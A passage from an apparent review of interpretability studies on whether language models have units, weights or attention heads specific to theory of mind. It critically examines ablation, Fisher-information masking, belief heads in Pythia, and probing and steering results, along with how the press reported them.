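### Arithmetic units matter more for belief questions

Jamaa and colleagues, a team of four that included two researchers from the earlier study, used the same twenty stories and selected units in the same way, but tested more and larger models. They tested 11 language models with up to 72 billion parameters and 5 vision-language models, which also accept images, with up to 90 billion. They gave the vision-language models only mathematical tests with images, so the results on beliefs come from the language models alone.

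These models answered false-belief questions from three collections:

- ToMi, with the same 231 false-belief questions.
- OpenToM, with 686 questions about longer stories whose characters have personalities and intentions.
- FanToM, with 642 questions about conversations that people join and leave, so that some of them miss what the others said.

Jamaa and colleagues disabled the top 1% of units and compared the effect with that of disabling 15 random sets of units or the units with the lowest t-values. The model answered each question by writing the letter of its choice. Disabling the top units didn't lower accuracy significantly more than disabling the controls on any of the three tests.

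Disabling the units with the lowest t-values also reduced accuracy, which the paper describes as unexpected. But these units respond strongly to photograph stories, so there was little reason to expect that disabling them would have no effect. The comparison with random units avoids this problem because those units aren't chosen for how they respond to the stories.

A null result from 11 models does not rule out a modest effect. With so few models, a paired t-test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is nearly as large as the standard deviation of the differences across models.

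The null result also conflicts less with the earlier study than it seems to. Only four of the earlier study's ten models appear in both studies, and only one of these, Llama-3.1-8B, is among the four models that probably showed an effect in the earlier one. The same kind of test on the earlier false-belief scores would not be significant either. On average, the ten models score 2.9 points lower with the selected units disabled than with random units disabled, which gives a t of about 0.7. If Qwen2.5-3B is left out, though, t rises to about 3.9, which is significant.

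Jamaa and colleagues also disabled units that they had selected with an arithmetic localizer, which compares hard problems, such as 151 + 192, with easy ones, such as 7 + 15. Brain researchers use similar contrasts to find the multiple-demand network, a group of regions that become more active as many different tasks get harder. On all three belief tests, the models lost more accuracy without the arithmetic units than without the theory-of-mind units.

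This result is strong evidence that the twenty stories don't pick out the units that belief questions depend on most. Such units may still exist. The arithmetic localizer used 100 problems of each kind, while the theory-of-mind localizer used ten stories of each kind, so the arithmetic ranking was probably less noisy. The arithmetic localizer may also have found units that help with any difficult question. Jamaa and colleagues didn't test the reverse, whether the theory-of-mind units matter for mathematics.

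The arithmetic localizer had a similar problem with mathematics. On MATH, a collection of mathematics problems, models did significantly worse without the units that respond most to easy arithmetic than without those that respond most to hard arithmetic. So at least part of the problem may come from the method rather than from theory of mind.

Besides the narrow range of stories, Jamaa and colleagues suspect a problem with where the localizer measures activations. It measures only the output of each layer, but complex reasoning may depend on activations inside a layer, such as those of its attention heads.

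### Beliefs and what speakers mean

Tsvilodub and colleagues asked the broader question of whether theory of mind and pragmatic language share machinery. Pragmatics is the part of language understanding that goes beyond the literal meaning of words. When Luca, stuck in traffic on the way to a wedding, says "Great, we'll be early", Giulia has to realize that he doesn't believe it. Brain imaging suggests that people use some of the same regions for both. The researchers use "functional integration" for the idea that language models also share machinery between the two abilities, and "functional specialization" for the idea that the machinery is separate.

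They first looked at scores alone, testing 48 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on 22 theory-of-mind datasets and 16 pragmatics datasets, which covered topics such as sarcasm, metaphor and indirect answers. Models that did better on one kind of test tended to do better on the other (correlation 0.68), which is unsurprising because larger models do better on both.

A more informative result is that, after controlling for model size and training type, a model's theory-of-mind score predicted its pragmatics score better than its scores on two general language tests did. The tests were BLiMP, in which a model has to prefer a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one, and SNLI, in which it judges whether one sentence follows from another. Neither measures general reasoning very well, so better reasoning might still explain higher scores on both theory of mind and pragmatics, without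 any shared social mechanism.

They also expected that, after accounting for the model's properties, accuracy would not depend on whether a task tested theory of mind or pragmatics. The estimated difference is close to zero, at −0.03, but its 95% interval runs from −0.74 to 0.67, so a large difference is also possible.

### Six predictions about ablation

Tsvilodub and colleagues ran the ablations on 20 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using their own set of 1,400 new stories. They built eight localizers. Five pool the target stories and the control stories, with one localizer for each of the four suites and one for all four together. The other three use the minimum statistic, which requires a unit to distinguish every kind of target from every kind of control. One of these is for LatentBeliefs, one for CommunicativeIntent, and one for the two combined.

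Each model was tested only on datasets where it scored above chance when intact. This left 19 to 24 datasets per model and excluded those where the model showed no ability that ablation could impair. The control ablation disabled an equal number of units with t-values close to zero.

The six predictions concern average effects over all models and localizers. A result is credible if its 95% interval excludes zero.

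| Prediction | Estimate | 95% interval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind gets worse without the selected units | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.35 | Supported |
| It suffers more than under control ablation | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.11 | Supported |
| Pragmatics gets worse without the selected units | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.39 | Supported |
| It suffers more than under control ablation | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.12 | Supported |
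| General language does not get worse | 0.13 | −0.10 to 0.35 | No credible drop |
| Pragmatics suffers more than general language | 0.17 | −0.07 to 0.41 | Not supported |

The estimates are probably in log-odds, the usual scale for the beta regression that produced them. If so, a drop of 0.25 would lower a model's accuracy from 70% to about 64.5%, and a drop of 0.06 would lower it from 70% to about 68.7%.

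The drop in theory-of-mind accuracy is therefore about four times as large relative to the intact model as relative to the control ablation. The difference between the two drops implies that the control ablation, which disables units that barely distinguish the stories, lowers accuracy by about 0.19. On average, roughly three quarters of the drop from the intact model does not depend on whether the units respond to theory-of-mind stories. The proportions for pragmatics are nearly the same.

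The general language result is weaker than the table suggests. The estimated drop of 0.13 is about half the drop in theory of mind, and it isn't credible mainly because the interval is so wide. This doesn't show that general language was unaffected. Comparing the two domains directly would be a better test of specificity. The last prediction made such a comparison, but only for pragmatics, and it failed. The table's estimates imply an even smaller difference between theory of mind and general language, about 0.12.

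Tsvilodub and colleagues say that effects on both theory of mind and pragmatics, with a smaller effect or none on general language, would support functional integration. One of the six predictions was unsupported, so they call their evidence suggestive, which seems about right. Their regression also has no separate terms for individual models or datasets, so the intervals don't directly measure how much the effect varies between models.

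### A few localizers account for the average

The overall estimates combine localizers with very different results. This table gives the effects on theory of mind, with 95% intervals for the comparison with control ablation:

| Localizer | Drop from intact model | Extra drop over control ablation |
|---|---|---|
| GameBeliefs | 0.59 | 0.49 (0.36 to 0.61) |
| LatentBeliefs, pooled | 0.34 | 0.27 (0.14 to 0.40) |
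| LatentBeliefs, minimum statistic | 0.26 | 0.14 (0.00 to 0.27) |
| All suites, pooled | 0.22 | −0.05 (−0.19 to 0.08) |
| MoralIntent | 0.19 | −0.11 (−0.24 to 0.02) |
| CommunicativeIntent, pooled | 0.14 | −0.05 (−0.19 to 0.08) |
| LatentBeliefs and CommunicativeIntent, minimum statistic | 0.14 | −0.04 (−0.17 to 0.09) |
| CommunicativeIntent, minimum statistic | 0.08 | −0.12 (−0.24 to 0.02) |

Only GameBeliefs and the two versions of LatentBeliefs select units that matter more than the controls, and one of these results is marginal. For the other five localizers, the controls appear to matter slightly more, although none of those differences is credible.

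The average extra drop across the eight localizers is about 0.07, close to the overall estimate of 0.06. Without GameBeliefs, the average is less than 0.01 because the positive results for LatentBeliefs and the negative results for the others cancel out. Leaving out GameBeliefs also reduces the average for pragmatics, from 0.07 to about 0.01.

GameBeliefs has the largest effect on theory of mind, but it is also the only localizer whose units credibly matter for general language. Disabling them lowers general language performance by 0.36, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.64.

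The pooled LatentBeliefs localizer provides the best evidence for units that specifically support theory of mind. Disabling its units lowers theory-of-mind scores clearly more than disabling control units does, by about 6 percentage points for a model that starts at 70%. The drop in general language performance is 0.20, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.50, so it remains unclear whether the effect is specific to theory of mind.

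Tsvilodub and colleagues point out that LatentBeliefs and GameBeliefs select units in similar layers. They suggest that these units may support reasoning about beliefs, percepts, desires and emotions, and that pragmatic language also draws on this reasoning.

CommunicativeIntent uses stories about irony and deceit, so it should be especially relevant to pragmatics, and the researchers call its failure puzzling. In the minimum-statistic version, disabling the control units harmed performance on pragmatics credibly more than disabling the selected units did. The answer format may be part of the reason. If this localizer mainly selects units that help produce answer words such as "ironic" or "literal", disabling them would do little harm on tests with other answers.

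The choice between pooling and the minimum statistic made no credible difference to the damage, although the two methods select partly different units. This suggests that some of the selected units could be left active without losing the effect. Model size made no credible difference either, which is some evidence against the idea that AlKhamissi and colleagues got mixed results because their models were small.

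### Keeping track of boxes

False-belief questions also require a model to track where things are. This ability, called entity tracking, needn't involve reasoning about minds. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested it in 13 of their models. In each of 670 items, the model reads a description of several boxes and has to complete a sentence about what one of them contains. They also tested analogies, such as whether "clothing" is to "jacket" as "bird" is to "pigeon" or to "dog".

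Disabling the selected units harmed entity tracking about as much as theory of mind and pragmatics. For most localizers, including LatentBeliefs and GameBeliefs, the harm to entity tracking was the largest. The effect on analogies was smaller or less consistent, so disabling the units doesn't seem to harm every kind of reasoning equally.

Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that theory of mind and pragmatics may share mechanisms for entity tracking as well as social reasoning. Their results fit that view but would look much the same if the selected units contributed nothing specifically social. A model that could no longer track where things are would fail false-belief questions even if it could still infer that people who miss a change have outdated beliefs.

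None of the three studies used ToMi's questions about where the object really is and where it was at the beginning, which would have been a fairly simple way to separate these possibilities. If a model still answered these questions correctly after the selected units were disabled but failed the belief questions, entity tracking alone couldn't explain the failure.

Entity tracking doesn't obviously explain the drop in pragmatics performance, since recognizing sarcasm rarely depends on where an object is. Perhaps the selected units help with something all three kinds of task require, such as using details from earlier in a text to choose an answer. BLiMP doesn't require that, because it only compares the probabilities of two sentences. This could be one reason general language performance fell less.

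### Why the studies reach different conclusions

The studies differ in almost every part of the procedure:

| | AlKhamissi and colleagues | Jamaa and colleagues | Tsvilodub and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested on beliefs | 10, up to 13 billion parameters | 11, up to 72 billion | 20, up to 72 billion |
| Stories in a localizer | 20 | 20 | 200 to 1,400 |
| Activations | Average over all tokens | Average over all tokens | Last token |
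| Selected units | Top 1%, highest t | Top 1%, highest t | Up to 1%, largest absolute t, significant only |
| Control units | Random, 3 sets | Random, 15 sets; lowest t | t close to zero, 1 set per localizer |
| Scoring | More probable answer | Letter the model writes | Most probable answer, adjusted for length |
| Tests | ToMi, false and true beliefs | ToMi, OpenToM and FanToM, false beliefs only | 19 to 24 theory-of-mind and pragmatics datasets per model; BLiMP and SNLI |

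AlKhamissi et al. and Jamaa et al. used the same stories and selected units in the same way, so the localizer can't explain why they reached different conclusions. The conclusions probably differ partly because the two groups tested different models, and partly because one looked at models separately while the other averaged over them.

The scoring method may also affect the results. When a model is scored on the answer letter it writes, it can fail because the ablation disrupted its ability to follow instructions, even if it would still assign the right answer a higher probability. If every ablation causes such failures, they could hide a difference between selected and random units. Nobody has scored the same ablations by both written letters and answer probabilities.

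Tsvilodub and colleagues emphasize that they found an effect with far more stories than AlKhamissi and colleagues used. More stories should make the selection less noisy, but that isn't enough on its own, since their localizer with all 1,400 stories did no better than its control, whereas GameBeliefs did best with only 200. The contrast between the stories seems to matter more than their number. They could test the effect of the number of stories directly by running LatentBeliefs with ten stories of each kind.

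The change from averaging over tokens to using the last token is at least as plausible an explanation, since averaging can hide a brief computation. But the studies that averaged used only twenty stories, and the study that used the last token had many more, so we can't separate the effect of the token method from that of the stories. Testing the original twenty stories with the last token, or the new stories with averaging, would separate them.

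The null result from Jamaa and colleagues and the overall result from Tsvilodub and colleagues may also both be right. An average extra drop of 0.06 amounts to little more than one percentage point, which is probably too small to detect with 11 models. The much larger effect of the pooled LatentBeliefs localizer is harder to reconcile with the null result, unless the new stories or the last token improved the selection of units.

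Tsvilodub and colleagues list further limits. They disabled at most 1% of units, and only by setting them to zero, which can give misleading results. All their tests are in English, and some have been public for years, so models may have seen the answers in training. They consider ablating whole groups of units coarse and recommend finer methods, such as swapping activations, to find out what individual units do.

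None of the three studies describes matching its control units to the selected ones by layer or by typical activation. LatentBeliefs selects units mainly in the middle and late layers, whereas random units come from all layers. Disabling a unit near the end leaves fewer layers to compensate for the loss, and setting a unit to zero is a larger change if its activation is usually large. Some of the extra damage could therefore come from where the selected units are or how active they are, even if they play no special part in understanding beliefs. A control set with the same number of units in each layer and similar typical activations would test this.

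## Searching the weights for theory-of-mind parameters

A localizer can rank a unit first even if that unit has no effect on the model's answers. Ranking weights by how much the answers depend on them avoids this problem. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) used such a ranking to search for theory-of-mind parameters. They found that changing a few thousandths of a percent of a model's weights can sharply lower its scores on belief stories. The change also harms abilities that have little to do with beliefs.

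### From gradients to a mask

A gradient measures how fast a model's error changes as one weight changes. Wu and colleagues gave each model a set of belief stories and computed the gradient of its error on the last token of each, for every weight. They then squared the gradients and averaged them over the stories:

$$\hat{F}_{jj} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial \theta_j}\right)^2$$

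Here $\ell_i$ is the error on story i, $\theta_j$ is weight j, and n is the number of stories. These averages are the diagonal entries of the empirical Fisher information matrix. In a trained model the average gradient should be close to zero, so the increase in error from a small change depends on how sharply the error curves upward, which the Fisher matrix approximates. Changing weight j by $\delta_j$ raises the average error by roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}\hat{F}_{jj}\delta_j^2$.

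The rest of the procedure has four steps:

1. In each weight matrix, mark the most sensitive weights on belief stories, up to a cutoff of at most 0.005%.
2. With the same cutoff, find the most sensitive weights on C4, a large collection of web text.
3. Unmark every weight that is on both lists.
4. Replace each weight that is still marked with the average of the unmarked weights in its matrix.

Wu and colleagues added steps 2 and 3 because changing all the weights from step 1 also made the models much worse at predicting ordinary text.

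Suppose a matrix has only three weights and the cutoff keeps two of them:

| Weight | Value | Gradients on two belief stories | Sensitivity on belief stories | Sensitivity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 3, 1 | 5 | 4 |
| B | −0.8 | 2, −2 | 4 | 2.9 |
| C | 0.1 | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 3 |

Parameters A and B are the most sensitive on belief stories, and A and C are the most sensitive on web text. B's two gradients average to zero, but its sensitivity is high because squaring the gradients removes their signs. A is unmarked because it is sensitive on both kinds of text, which leaves only B. B's value is then changed from −0.8 to 0.3, the average of A and C.

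B counts as a theory-of-mind weight here even though the model's performance on web text depends on it almost as much as on C. The real procedure has the same weakness. With a cutoff of 0.003%, it excludes a candidate weight only if that weight is also in the top 0.003% for web text, so a candidate just below that line still counts as a theory-of-mind weight.

Web text is also a much weaker control than photograph stories. To finish a belief story, the model has to repeat a word such as "drawer" from earlier in the text. Predicting most words of a web page doesn't require this. Some of the example prompts are even about where the keys really are, rather than where a character believes they are. Weights that help the model retrieve any detail from a story could therefore be mistaken for theory-of-mind weights.

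### Most of the belief score comes from true beliefs

Wu and colleagues tested 15 models on stories from a 2024 study by Michal Kosinski. In some, a character finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". In others, someone moves an object while its owner is away. Each kind of story has one false-belief version and three true-belief versions. In the true-belief versions, for example, the owner watches the move or hears about it afterwards. The reported score is an average over all eight versions, so true-belief versions make up three quarters of the stories it covers.

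The table separates the two. It gives all scores as percentages, before and after the change to the weights. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Model | Reported average | False beliefs | True beliefs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 61.69 → 49.00 | 57.0 → 26.0 | 63.3 → 56.7 | 6.14 → 7.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64.88 → 47.88 | 72.5 → 35.0 | 62.3 → 52.2 | 7.22 → 8.37 |
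| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.88 → 43.44 | 48.8 → 18.8 | 72.9 → 51.7 | 6.85 → 8.12 |
| Qwen2-7B | 64.69 → 47.81 | 38.8 → 38.8 | 73.3 → 50.8 | 7.14 → 7.70 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 60.81 → 51.69 | 77.8 → 80.0 | 55.2 → 42.3 | 8.30 → 8.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38.25 → 38.13 | 14.5 → 33.8 | 46.2 → 39.6 | 7.46 → 8.20 |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 61.81 → 63.44 | 67.3 → 67.8 | 60.0 → 62.0 | 7.77 → 7.67 |

Across the 14 models other than Jamba, the average drop is about 9 points for false beliefs and 13 for true beliefs, and nine of the 14 lose more on true beliefs. The top three models are exceptions. They lose at least 30 points on false beliefs and much less on true ones, which is what damage to theory of mind might look like. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the reported average barely changes because a large gain on false beliefs cancels a loss on true ones.

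One possible explanation is that the change biases a model's answers. A bias toward naming what is really in the bag would mainly lower the false-belief score, and the opposite bias would mainly lower the true-belief score.

Wu and colleagues tried 25 cutoffs per model, from 0.0002% to 0.005%, and reported the one that lowered the belief score most. Because the scores are noisy, choosing the lowest of 25 will tend to exaggerate the drop. The headline figure of 0.001% is only approximate, since the reported cutoffs are 0.003% for Llama-3-8B (about 200,000 weights at most) and 0.004% for Qwen2.5-7B.

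Noise can't explain drops of 20 points, because changing the same number of random weights had virtually no effect. This control shows that the selected weights are unusually important, but not that they are important for theory of mind in particular. A better control would change the weights most sensitive on another demanding task.

### Copying and general knowledge also suffer

Perplexity rose in 13 of the 14 models, including by 21% in Llama-3-8B and 19% in Qwen2.5-7B, although Wu and colleagues call the increases marginal. The three models whose false-belief scores fell most also had the three largest proportional increases in perplexity, so their general language ability was damaged too.

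The models also got worse at repeating passages of 2 to 100 tokens word for word, especially long ones. Wu and colleagues treat this task as a test of "contextual localization", the ability to locate information in a text. However, their score is the share of the passage's tokens that appear anywhere in the model's output. A model that repeated every word in the wrong order would get a perfect score, so the test measures whether a model can reproduce the words and is weak evidence of whether it can locate them in the passage.

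Most models also lost accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Accuracy fell most in business ethics, logical fallacies and moral scenarios, and fell less or improved in global facts and high-school mathematics. Wu and colleagues consider the subjects with the largest drops to be closer to theory of mind. That is plausible for some moral scenarios, but spotting a logical fallacy doesn't obviously require reasoning about what anyone believes.

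### Rotary encoding and attention sinks

Wu and colleagues propose that the damage comes from disrupting how models represent word order. An attention head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each token it can read from. The larger the dot product, the more information the head takes from that token.

Most current models add word order to this comparison with rotary position encoding, or RoPE. It splits queries and keys into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Suppose a pair turns 30° per token. A query at position 12 turns 360° and a key at position 10 turns 300°, a difference of 60°. At positions 112 and 110 the difference is also 60°, so position affects the comparison only through the distance between the tokens.

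Rotary encoding rotates each pair of query and key dimensions at its own frequency. Fast pairs distinguish neighboring tokens, while slow ones hardly turn over a paragraph. The largest query and key values tend to be in a few pairs, often slow ones. Wu and colleagues found that the sensitive weights cluster at the same frequencies. In layer 2 of Llama-3-8B, for example, both the query and key values and the sensitive weights peak around pairs 39 and 40 of 64.

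They conclude that changing these weights disrupts positional encoding. But by their own formula, a pair at that position rotates only about 7° over a 100-token story, so it carries little information about word order within the story. Damaging it probably affects how the model compares content more than how it compares positions.

The next step in the proposed mechanism involves attention sinks. A head's attention shares across tokens must add up to 1, even when no token is relevant. In many models, most of the surplus goes to the first token, called an attention sink, which is usually a marker for the start of the text. At positions where attention shifted, the change to the weights widened the average angle between the query and the first token's key from 66.5° to 69.2°. A wider angle means a smaller dot product, so more attention goes to other tokens. In one head, attention moved from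 words such as "the" and "of" to commas.

The averages that Wu and colleagues report suggest that about two thirds of the first token's lost advantage comes from changes in the other tokens' dot products, although they attribute the shift to the first token and say the other dot products hardly change. This is a rough estimate, made by multiplying the average lengths by the cosine of the average angle. It gives a dot product of about 22 for the first token before the change and 18 after it. For the other tokens, whose keys are about five times as long, the dot product goes from −35 to −26.

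They also count a sink as shifted if its attention changes by more than 0.01, so a drop from 0.80 to 0.78 would qualify. By this measure, more than 30% of the sinks in layer 10 shifted. They don't report a direct test of the mechanism, which would be to restore attention to the first token and check whether the belief scores recover.

The main evidence that rotary encoding matters comes from Jamba, which doesn't use it. No cutoff lowered Jamba's belief scores. But Jamba also has a more basic difference from the other models, since it combines attention with Mamba layers, which carry a running summary of the text. With only one model of this kind, we can't tell which difference is responsible.

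If the proposed mechanism is right, it is a reason not to call these theory-of-mind parameters. Every step in it concerns how a model directs attention within a text, which almost any task requires.

### How the result became a social-reasoning circuit

The study appeared in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence* on August 28, 2025, under a new title, *How large language models encode theory-of-mind*. Nobody seems to have published a reply.

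The preprint's abstract mentions the damage to contextual localization and language understanding. It calls the weights "ToM-sensitive", which is accurate, since a weight can be sensitive on belief stories and on many other texts. But the preprint also says the procedure isolates parameters "specifically sensitive to ToM tasks", a claim its results don't support.

Later accounts made stronger claims. In a December 2025 talk, *Sparsity and Scaling*, Wu described the goal as isolating "parameters exclusive to ToM reasoning" and warned that compressing a model could wipe out its "social circuits". Wu also covered the damage to copying and general knowledge. Stevens Institute of Technology announced "a small, specialized set of internal connections to handle social reasoning" in *Mind Readers*, a 2025 press release about work by two of its professors.

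News sites repeated this. Digital Watch's *Language models mimic human belief reasoning* refers to a "small, specialised internal circuit". Petrova (2025), in *Social reasoning in AI traced to an extremely small set of parameters*, gave a fuller account, including the wider damage and the possibility that the skill comes from more basic language mechanisms. But Petrova still took the random control as a sign that the weights have a specialized function, and the contrast with Jamba as confirmation of the role of rotary encoding.

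Wu and colleagues found weights that matter for theory-of-mind performance, but they didn't trace a circuit, which is a set of connected components that together carry out a computation, such as working out a character's belief from a story. The press release also includes the hope that models could save energy by activating only the parameters needed for a task. The study offers little support for this, because Wu and colleagues never tested whether a model could answer belief questions with the selected weights and without most of the others.

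### "Belief heads" in Pythia

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, used Fisher information to rank attention heads instead of single weights. Mechanist is a system of AI agents that generates hypotheses about language models and runs experiments to test them. In one case study, published in August 2026, it compared three kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt states first | What the model has to fill in | Right answer |
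|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Where the 2026 World Cup final takes place | New Jersey |
| James believes it is in Los Angeles | Where it takes place in reality | New Jersey |
| James believes it is in Los Angeles | Where James thinks it takes place | Los Angeles |

Wang and colleagues call the second kind "personal belief" and the third "attributed belief". "Reality questions" and "belief questions" are clearer names, because the second kind asks for a fact. The system computed the sensitivity of every weight on each kind of prompt, combined the values within each head, and excluded heads that were also important for plain factual questions. It then set the top heads to zero. These are the results for Pythia-1B, a small model whose developers released copies from throughout its training:

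| Version of Pythia-1B | Belief questions | Reality questions | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.86 | 0.78 | 7.96 |
| Without head 1 in layer 4 | 0.34 | 0.71 | 8.05 |
| Without three heads in layers 7, 9 and 12 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 8.23 |

Disabling random heads, or the same number of random weights, changed little. Wang and colleagues also set criteria for a successful localization. The target score has to fall by at least 0.30, and by clearly more than it does when random heads are disabled. The scores on the other two kinds of question can't fall by more than 0.10, and perplexity can't rise by more than 5%. Only four of the 14 models with rotary encoding in Wu and colleagues' study would meet the perplexity limit, and none of those four lost more than 9 points on false beliefs.

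The heads separate belief questions from reality questions, but it is much less clear that they distinguish beliefs from facts. The prompt for the belief question already contains "Los Angeles", so the model only has to repeat it. The score also compares only the answer in the prompt and the true answer. Without the three later heads, the model ranks the answer in the prompt higher for all belief questions and 79% of reality questions. Without the layer-4 head, it ranks the true answer higher for about two thirds of each kind. We would expect these results if the layer-4 head helps copy the answer from the prompt and the later heads promote the fact learned in training.

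Steele and colleagues show how much copying can inflate a score. They asked a 3-billion-parameter model what one character thinks another character believes about an object's color. The model scored 0.94 when the text mentioned only one color, but 0.28 when it mentioned two, which is below the 0.50 expected from guessing between them.

Pythia models also fail when they have to infer a belief that the text doesn't state. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, tested them on 192 short stories. In one, David puts wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge, either while he is out or while he is there. The Pythia models performed at chance regardless of size. Attention heads in this family may well help a model report a belief that the text states, but they probably don't enable it to infer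 one.

The system found similar heads in other models, including two small Qwen2.5 models in which the belief head is in the first layer. A head there reads token vectors that no earlier layer has processed, so the model has not yet computed who believes what. The head could pass on information that later layers need to interpret the sentence, but calling it a belief head seems misleading. Wang and colleagues could test the copying explanation with a prompt in which a brochure, rather than James, gives Los Angeles as the location, but they report no such control.

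Wang and colleagues also tracked the heads through Pythia-1B's training. Accuracy on belief questions was already high after 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, while accuracy on reality questions rose later and more gradually. Disabling the belief head did more damage as training went on, and disabling the reality heads removed the later gains on reality questions. They conclude that the heads emerge alongside the abilities they support.

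The evidence for this is stronger for the reality heads. If the model answered belief questions well at 2,000 steps, when disabling the belief head did less damage, other parts of the model probably contributed much of that performance. The order also fits the copying explanation, since a model could learn to repeat a word from the prompt before it learns enough facts to avoid doing so.

Finally, Wang and colleagues strengthened the heads instead of disabling them. A small classifier identified the kind of question from the model's activations, and the system amplified the matching heads. On 149 new facts, this raised accuracy by a net 15.3 percentage points for Pythia-410M, 8.8 for Pythia-1B and 3.5 for Pythia-2.8B. Specifying the kind of answer in the prompt added at most 3.1 points. The largest gain was in Pythia-410M, where the system had found no clean localization, so amplifying a head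 can improve the answers even when it doesn't meet the criteria for a belief head.

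## Reading beliefs from activations and steering them

Ranking units or weights can show which parts of a model respond to belief stories, or matter for them, but not what information those parts carry. Linear probes test this more directly by predicting a character's belief from the model's activations, which they do moderately well. Shifting the activations along a probe's direction can also change the model's answers about beliefs. However, probes read what is true in a story much more easily than what a character thinks is true, and some of the gains from steering may only be changes in the model's bias.

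The approach has a precedent in neuroscience. In 2021 Mohsen Jamali and colleagues reported that single neurons in the human dorsomedial prefrontal cortex encode information about other people's beliefs. In 2023 Jamali, Ziv Williams and Jing Cai looked for something similar in language models, and reported units that respond differently to true-belief and false-belief stories. A unit could show this difference without encoding beliefs, because only one kind of story contains "does not see".

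### Why a probe needs both kinds of story

The story about Noor's milk pitcher comes from BigToM, a set of short stories that GPT-4 wrote from templates. Zhu and colleagues trained their probes on these stories. For every attention head, they recorded the output at the last token, a vector x, and fitted

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

Here w holds one weight for each number in x, b is a constant, and σ turns the result into a probability. Training adjusts w and b until the probability is high for statements labeled true and low for the rest. They trained one probe on whether the statement is true in the story and another on whether it is true for the character:

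| Noor sees the swap | Statement says the pitcher contains | True in the story | True for Noor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Oat milk | No | No |
| No | Almond milk | Yes | No |
| No | Oat milk | No | Yes |

With equal numbers of all four, a probe that had only learned what is true in the story would score 50% on Noor's belief.

The design also makes it hard for a linear probe to compute Noor's belief itself. A linear probe gives each piece of information a fixed weight, but Noor seeing the swap has to count in favor of almond milk and against oat milk. If a head's output contained only two separate facts, whether the statement is true and whether Noor saw the swap, a linear probe could get at most three of the four rows right, or 75%, with all its errors in one kind of story. A higher score suggests that the head's output already combines the two facts.

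### Truth is easier to read than belief

These are the best heads in Mistral-7B-Instruct, with accuracies averaged over 100 random splits of the data:

| What the probe predicts | Best head | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| True in the story | Layer 14, head 31 | 97.8% | 50% |
| True for the character | Layer 10, head 16 | 78.3% | 50% |
| Both labels at once | Layer 12, head 27 | 79.0% | 25% |

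Many heads could predict what is true in the story, and the ten best at this are in layers 13 to 15. Most heads predicted the character's belief no better than chance, and the ten best at predicting it are all in layer 10. DeepSeek-7B-Chat showed the same bias toward what is true in the story.

The best head for the character's belief has an accuracy only slightly above 75%. It scored 80.7% on true-belief stories and 76.2% on false-belief ones, so its errors aren't confined to one kind of story, and it probably carries some combined information. Zhu and colleagues also tested their heads against a 75% baseline and report very small p-values. But their 100 splits reuse the same stories and so aren't independent experiments, which means the p-values overstate the evidence.

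The result for both labels at once is weaker than it looks. A joint probe chooses among the table's four rows, and a linear boundary can separate any one row from the other three. The probe could therefore score 100% using only the two separate facts, even in a head that doesn't represent what Noor believes.

Truth in the story may also be easy to read because of how the statements are worded. In most of the examples that Zhu and colleagues print, the unexpected change is a mishap, such as a wave damaging the coral, a cat crushing the tomatoes or flowers wilting overnight. The statement that is true in the story therefore usually sounds like bad news, and a probe could do well by recognizing words such as "damaged" and "empty".

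### Pushing the answers toward the character's view

To test whether the model uses this information, Zhu and colleagues changed the outputs of the 16 heads with the best probes while Mistral was answering:

$$x' = x + \alpha s \theta$$

The direction θ comes from the probe's weights, s is the standard deviation of the head's output along that direction, and α sets the steering strength. The model then chose between two possible answers to a question about what the character believes. The scores are percentages, and "both" means the model answered correctly on the true-belief and false-belief versions of the same story.

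| Direction added | Mistral: true, false, both | DeepSeek: true, false, both |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95, 33, 31 | 73, 47, 37 |
| Random | 97, 33, 32 | 72, 49, 40 |
| Toward "true for the character" | 96, 30, 29 | 73, 50, 42 |
| Away from "true in the story" | 84, 49, 41 | 65, 46, 44 |
| Toward "true for the character, false in the story" | 85, 66, 58 | 63, 74, 38 |

The direction from the character probe alone barely changed the answers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a stronger signal about what was actually true overpowered it. The joint probe's direction worked best, but that probe doesn't need a combined representation of belief. Steering along its direction might add information closer to "the character didn't see this" than to "the character believes this".

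Steering improved Mistral's ability to tell the two versions of a story apart, but not DeepSeek's. A model that ignores what the character saw gives the same answer to both versions, so it gets exactly one right. The scores imply that the share of stories with exactly one right answer fell from 66% to 35% for Mistral after steering, but rose from 46% to 61% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's false-belief score went up mostly because the steered model favored the outdated answer.

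Zhu and colleagues then steered with the same directions on other tasks. On questions about what the character would do, Mistral's false-belief score rose from 30% to 40% and its true-belief score fell by two points. On questions that required inferring the belief from the character's actions, its false-belief score rose from 22% to 38%, but its true-belief score fell from 91% to 73%. On ToMi, whose stories are quite different, the false-belief score rose from 63.8% to 71.0%. The score on MMLU's exam questions barely changed, so steering didn't do general damage.

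Van Duijn and colleagues treat the probes' success on several tasks as a sign that the represented beliefs matter causally, but probing can't establish that, no matter how many tasks it works on. The transferred steering is better evidence, although none of the steering studies here compares its belief direction with one taken from photograph stories.

### Larger models and small changes of prompt

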